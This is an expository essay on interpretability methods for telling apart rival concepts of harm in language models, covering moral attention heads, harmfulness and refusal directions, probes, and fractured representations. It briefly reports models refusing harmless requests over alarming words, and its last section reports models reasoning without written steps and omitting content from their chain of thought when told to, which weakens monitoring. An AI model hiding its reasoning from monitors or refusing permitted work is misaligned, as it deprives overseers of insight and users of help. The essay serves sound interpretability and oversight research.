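A probe or a feature can detect a fact under either rule, because a model may represent the fact without using it in its verdict. Patching and ablation separate the rules, as does comparing the system's verdicts on the two descriptions, but they also show which components compare outcomes. If the same components do this in cases about drugs, money and friendship, we have more reason to expect the model to compare outcomes in a case nobody has tested.

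### Shared machinery for moral and other verdicts

When researchers find a component that changes a model's moral verdict, they still have to work out what it responds to. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) begins with the prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", which a model might complete with "justified" or "wrong". A component that affects the answer could be responding to the moral content, to the fact that conduct is being judged by a norm of any kind, or just to the word "morally".

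They tested these three readings on 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Seven were base models, and the other seven were versions of those models trained to follow instructions. In each model, they used an initial set of prompts to locate the ten attention heads that most distinguished moral pairs from neutral ones. Then they wrote new minimal pairs to find out what those heads do.

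In the moral pairs, one version is morally better, such as comforting a crying child rather than mocking them. Other pairs involve a different norm, such as prudence (inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip) or etiquette (greeting or avoiding the host of a party). Descriptive pairs concern only how good a thing or situation is. Five annotators who did not know the intended categories rated 242 pairs, and 227 met criteria set beforehand. Of these, 80 were moral, 107 involved other norms and 40 were descriptive. On a moral scale from 0 to 3, the annotators rated the moral pairs 2.8 on average and the pairs about other norms 0.2.

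The researchers scored each answer by adding up the probabilities of 14 positive words, such as "acceptable", and subtracting those of 14 negative ones. For each pair, they ran the worse version with one head's output copied from the better version, and recorded the change in score, *e*. Since nearly every head had larger effects on moral prompts than on the original neutral ones, they compared shares of the effect instead of raw sizes:

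share of head *k* = |*e*ₖ| / the sum of |*e*| over all heads in the model.

The ten located heads had about the same share on moral pairs as on pairs about other norms, whereas specifically moral heads should have a larger share on moral pairs. Pooled over the 14 models, the ratio of the two shares was 1.00, with a 97.5% confidence interval of 0.92 to 1.07. Without the word "morally" in the prompt, it was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96). Both intervals lie within 0.8 to 1.25, the range the researchers had chosen in advance to count as no meaningful difference. Without the word, the ten heads still had four to five times the share of ten random heads, so they weren't just responding to it.

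Ablation gave similar results. With "morally" in the prompt, removing the ten heads reduced the models' preference for the better version by a median of 23% on moral pairs and 28% on pairs about other norms. Liga and colleagues also used 400 one-sentence scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark. Removing the heads reduced the difference between the scores of acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for random sets of ten heads.

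Relying on the sparse autoencoders alone would have been misleading. The features that had seemed moral in the initial search mostly tracked the word "morally". They activated almost as strongly on "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as on a moral phrase, and barely activated on moral phrases without the word. When descriptive and moral phrases both ended in "morally", the features activated 70% to 99% as strongly on the descriptive ones. The autoencoders also captured little of the difference between the two versions of a pair, so a model could contain a distinction that they missed.

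The models represented which kind of norm was at stake. When a phrase ended in "is a matter of", the norm to which the models gave the highest probability matched the annotators' choice 81% to 92% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five norms. A probe could also identify the norm from the output of the located heads with 83% accuracy, but it did just as well on ten random heads. This shows that a successful probe is weak evidence of what a component is for. In the eight smallest models, the researchers removed or exchanged the direction in the hidden state that carries this information. In seven of them, this weakened moral verdicts by 2% to 11% and weakened other verdicts less or not at all.

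### How a verdict of harm might be built

Liga and colleagues used moral pairs that involve fairness, honesty, consent, property and loyalty as well as harm, so they did not study harm separately. Their results still suggest that these models have no special mechanism for harm and reach a verdict mainly through a general judgment of good and bad. Information about the kind of case seems to make a small difference.

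Another of their tests, which bears more directly on harm, used 58 pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person and nobody's conduct is in question, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the word "morally", the located heads accounted for the same share of the effect on these pairs as on pairs about norms. The heads therefore seem to be involved in judging both how well things go for someone and how well someone behaves. This fits the idea that harm is a comparison applied to welfare, but they did not test for the comparison, and none of the example pairs states how the person would otherwise have fared.

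If a model relies mainly on a general sense of good and bad, it might call the slowed decline harmful because the patient ends up sick, without comparing his condition with anything. Repeating the study with pairs that differ only in what would have happened without treatment could test this. If the same heads carried the effect of that change, they would be involved in the comparison that Rule B requires.

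Judging an act also differs from choosing one. Liga and colleagues asked the models to choose between the two versions in each pair. Removing the located heads still weakened the preference for the morally better option by a median of 24%, but the effect was larger than that of removing any random set of heads in only six of the 14 models. In the other eight, choices may depend on other components. A hospital that uses a system to choose treatments would want to examine the system's internals while it is choosing, because findings from when it judges acts may not carry over.

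The pattern was the same in all three model families and at every size tested, which is some reason to expect it in larger models. But the leading systems of late 2026 are far more capable than a 14-billion-parameter model, and they often reason at length before answering. The study also used short English phrases and gave the instruction-trained models plain text to complete instead of a conversation. Even in the models tested, removing the ten heads left most of the preference in place, and Liga and colleagues say they cannot yet tell exactly what each head computes.

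### Recognizing harm and refusing a request

To test whether a model avoids harm, developers often count how many harmful requests it refuses. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. They took the average hidden state at the end of harmful requests, subtracted the average for harmless requests, and called the result the *harmfulness direction*. They obtained a *refusal direction* from a later point, just before the model begins its reply.

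The models sometimes refused harmless requests, perhaps because of an alarming word. At the end of such a request, the hidden state was closer to those of other harmless requests, but just before the reply it was closer to those of requests the model refuses.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a model's hidden state can make it refuse, so refusals alone can't distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed harmless requests, such as how to "kill" the lights in a room, by asking whether the request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from no to yes, while adding the refusal direction tended to leave it at no.

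A refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model has classified something as harmful. The harmfulness direction is better evidence, because it changes the model's answer to a question about harm. But it comes from requests that are nearly all clearly harmful or clearly harmless, and Rule A and Rule B would presumably agree about most of them. The direction could equally represent what bad requests typically have in common.

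### Probes that find a correlate

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) show how easily a probe can learn something other than harm. They trained probes to separate harmful requests from ordinary instructions, using the hidden states of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters. The probes classified more than 98% of further examples from the same datasets correctly, but only 0% to 43% of harmful requests from two other datasets. The probes still classified 79% to 95% of new ordinary instructions correctly, so they were classifying most unfamiliar requests as harmless.

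Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by replacing the harmful content of requests with something innocent and keeping the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes trained on the original requests classified 63% to 92% of the innocent versions as harmful. When the researchers paraphrased the innocent versions, the probes' accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. A simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases usually scored above 95% on the original datasets. The probes had apparently learned the phrasing of requests in these datasets, along with certain trigger words.

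Wang and colleagues argue that accuracy should not drop so sharply if the hidden states encode a stable notion of harmfulness. This seems too strong. A hidden state can represent both the phrasing of a request and its harmfulness, and a probe will use whichever best separates its training examples. Their results are strong evidence against these probes but weaker evidence about the models. A probe can do much better when the training pairs have matched wording. Liga and colleagues applied a classifier trained on their main pairs to new pairs that differed only in who would suffer, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt or your own. The classifier picked out the moral version 90% of the time.

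A probe for harm trained on scratches and lunches can, like the system it examines, learn Rule A, Rule B or simply injury. It might then misclassify the slowed decline even though the model judges the case correctly. It would be better to train a separate probe for each comparison, using cases where the comparisons conflict, and then use patching to find out which comparison affects the verdict. Like minimal pairs, this method only works for rival rules that someone has thought of.

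### Identical outputs from different internals

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that give the same output for essentially every input. Each takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so one picture shows all of the network's outputs. The first network draws a skull and came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The researchers gave the second network the same layout, started it from random weights, and trained it by the usual method to reproduce the skull, and the two pictures look identical.

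Because the networks are small, the researchers could also draw the activity of every neuron as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained copy, the activity is patchy and shows no symmetry until the output layer. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network can open the mouth wider or make the skull wink, while changing one in the copy distorts the picture in meaningless ways.

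Kumar and colleagues call the copy's internal organization a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because several disconnected pieces do what one could do, and entangled because changing one thing also changes others that should be independent. They suggest that large models may have the same problem. For example, they report that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong for chickens, ducks and geese.

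If a model's concept of harm were fractured, one mechanism might compare outcomes in medical cases and another in financial cases. If both currently followed Rule B, testing the model's verdicts would not reveal the split. The split would matter when developers trained the model further, because correcting its baseline in medical cases could leave the financial baseline unchanged or alter something unrelated.

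The skull shows that networks with identical outputs can have very different internals, but it is weak evidence about how common this is in language models. The networks are tiny, and the original came from an unusual process of human selection. GPT-3's mistake has other possible explanations, such as training data that contained more sums about stationery. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such mistakes may disappear as models grow, but argue that the underlying fracture could remain.

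Conversely, one network can have several good explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. In each case, they found several *circuits* (sets of connected components) that reproduced the network's behaviour. A single circuit could also have several interpretations, and several algorithms could pass the usual causal tests.

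A researcher who looks inside a model can still test only a finite number of examples, so more than one explanation may fit the results. If the researcher patches the model only on scratches and lunches, "compares the person with how she was" and "compares the person with how she would have been" may both describe the same circuit. Some of the explanations that fit will make different predictions about untested cases, and the researcher can run the model on those cases to see which is right. Others may differ only in how they divide up the same computation, which matters much less to anyone who wants to know what the model will classify as harmful.

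### Learning from how a model adapts

Another approach is to teach a model something new and see how it generalizes. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, point out that a standard probe may be able to read several descriptions of a situation from the same hidden states without showing which one the model uses. Their *inductive bias probe* trains the model on many small artificial tasks and examines how the model extends each one to new inputs, rather than reading its hidden states.

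In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 109 million parameters to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were nearly perfect. Then they trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which anyone using Newton's laws could calculate from the masses and distances. The model did badly. When the researchers searched for a formula that matched its answers, they got a different nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of solar systems. A comparison model that directly received the masses, positions and velocities did recover Newton's law.

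For situations with a limited number of states, Vafa and colleagues use two measures:

- respecting states = the probability that two inputs in the same state get the same prediction;
- distinguishing states = 1 − the probability that two inputs in different states get the same prediction.

They applied these to the board game Othello, where the state is the arrangement of pieces and the model sees only a list of moves. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, scored 0.70 for respecting states and 0.62 for distinguishing them. An untrained network of the same design scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training made the model more likely to treat different boards alike. When the researchers trained another type of model to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right. It apparently kept only as much of the board as it needed to predict the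 next move.

A model that learns about harm from familiar verdicts could likewise retain only the information needed to reproduce those verdicts. A researcher could test this with the four kinds of case that Rule A and Rule B define. They would assign each kind an arbitrary colour, train the model on a few examples and check which colours it gave the rest, then repeat this with many different colour assignments. A model that tracked only the drop from a person's earlier welfare would tend to give slowed declines the same colour as scratches, even when their assigned colours differed.

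The test can be run without knowing where or how the model stores the information. But further training changes the model, so a failure may partly reflect the training method. Vafa and colleagues' main experiments also used models trained on a single subject. A large language model has been trained on text about medicine, compensation and blame, and could probably learn either colouring from enough examples. The test would then measure which comparison the model learns more easily, which is useful evidence about how it would extend an ambiguous instruction.

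### Asking the model for its reasons

Asking a model why it called a treatment harmless would be much simpler, but its answer may be a plausible justification that it produced after reaching the verdict some other way. For example, it might reply that the patient would have been sicker without the drug, which sounds like Rule B, even if it hadn't used that rule. The reasoning a model writes before it answers, called its *chain of thought*, looks like better evidence, particularly when the problem is too hard to solve without writing anything down.

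That condition is getting harder to meet. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make these models possible to oversee are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without written working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

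Deciding whether 35 is less than 50 or more than 20 takes far less reasoning than that. A leading model could judge the slowed decline without writing down any steps, so any reasoning it did write might not have affected its verdict. According to the news report, recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use.

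Models will probably keep getting harder to monitor through their written reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied how OpenAI's training methods affect this reasoning. Models that were better at predicting text after pretraining could also reason better without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over what it wrote. The researchers describe their measures of both abilities as imperfect, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor this way.

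OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* argues that written reasoning can still be useful for most practical purposes without being a faithful account of how the model reached its answer, as long as an observer can use it to predict things such as whether the model will cause harm. This standard is reasonable for stopping dangerous actions, but it is less helpful for finding out which concept of harm a model uses, because a model could write about the untreated outcome every time and still follow Rule A.

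It is safer to treat a model's stated reason as a hypothesis about its verdict and test it. If the model's answer is that the drug was harmless because the patient would otherwise have dropped to 20, a tester can change the 20 to 50 in a fresh conversation and ask again. If the answer is still that the drug was harmless, the stated reason does not explain the verdict.
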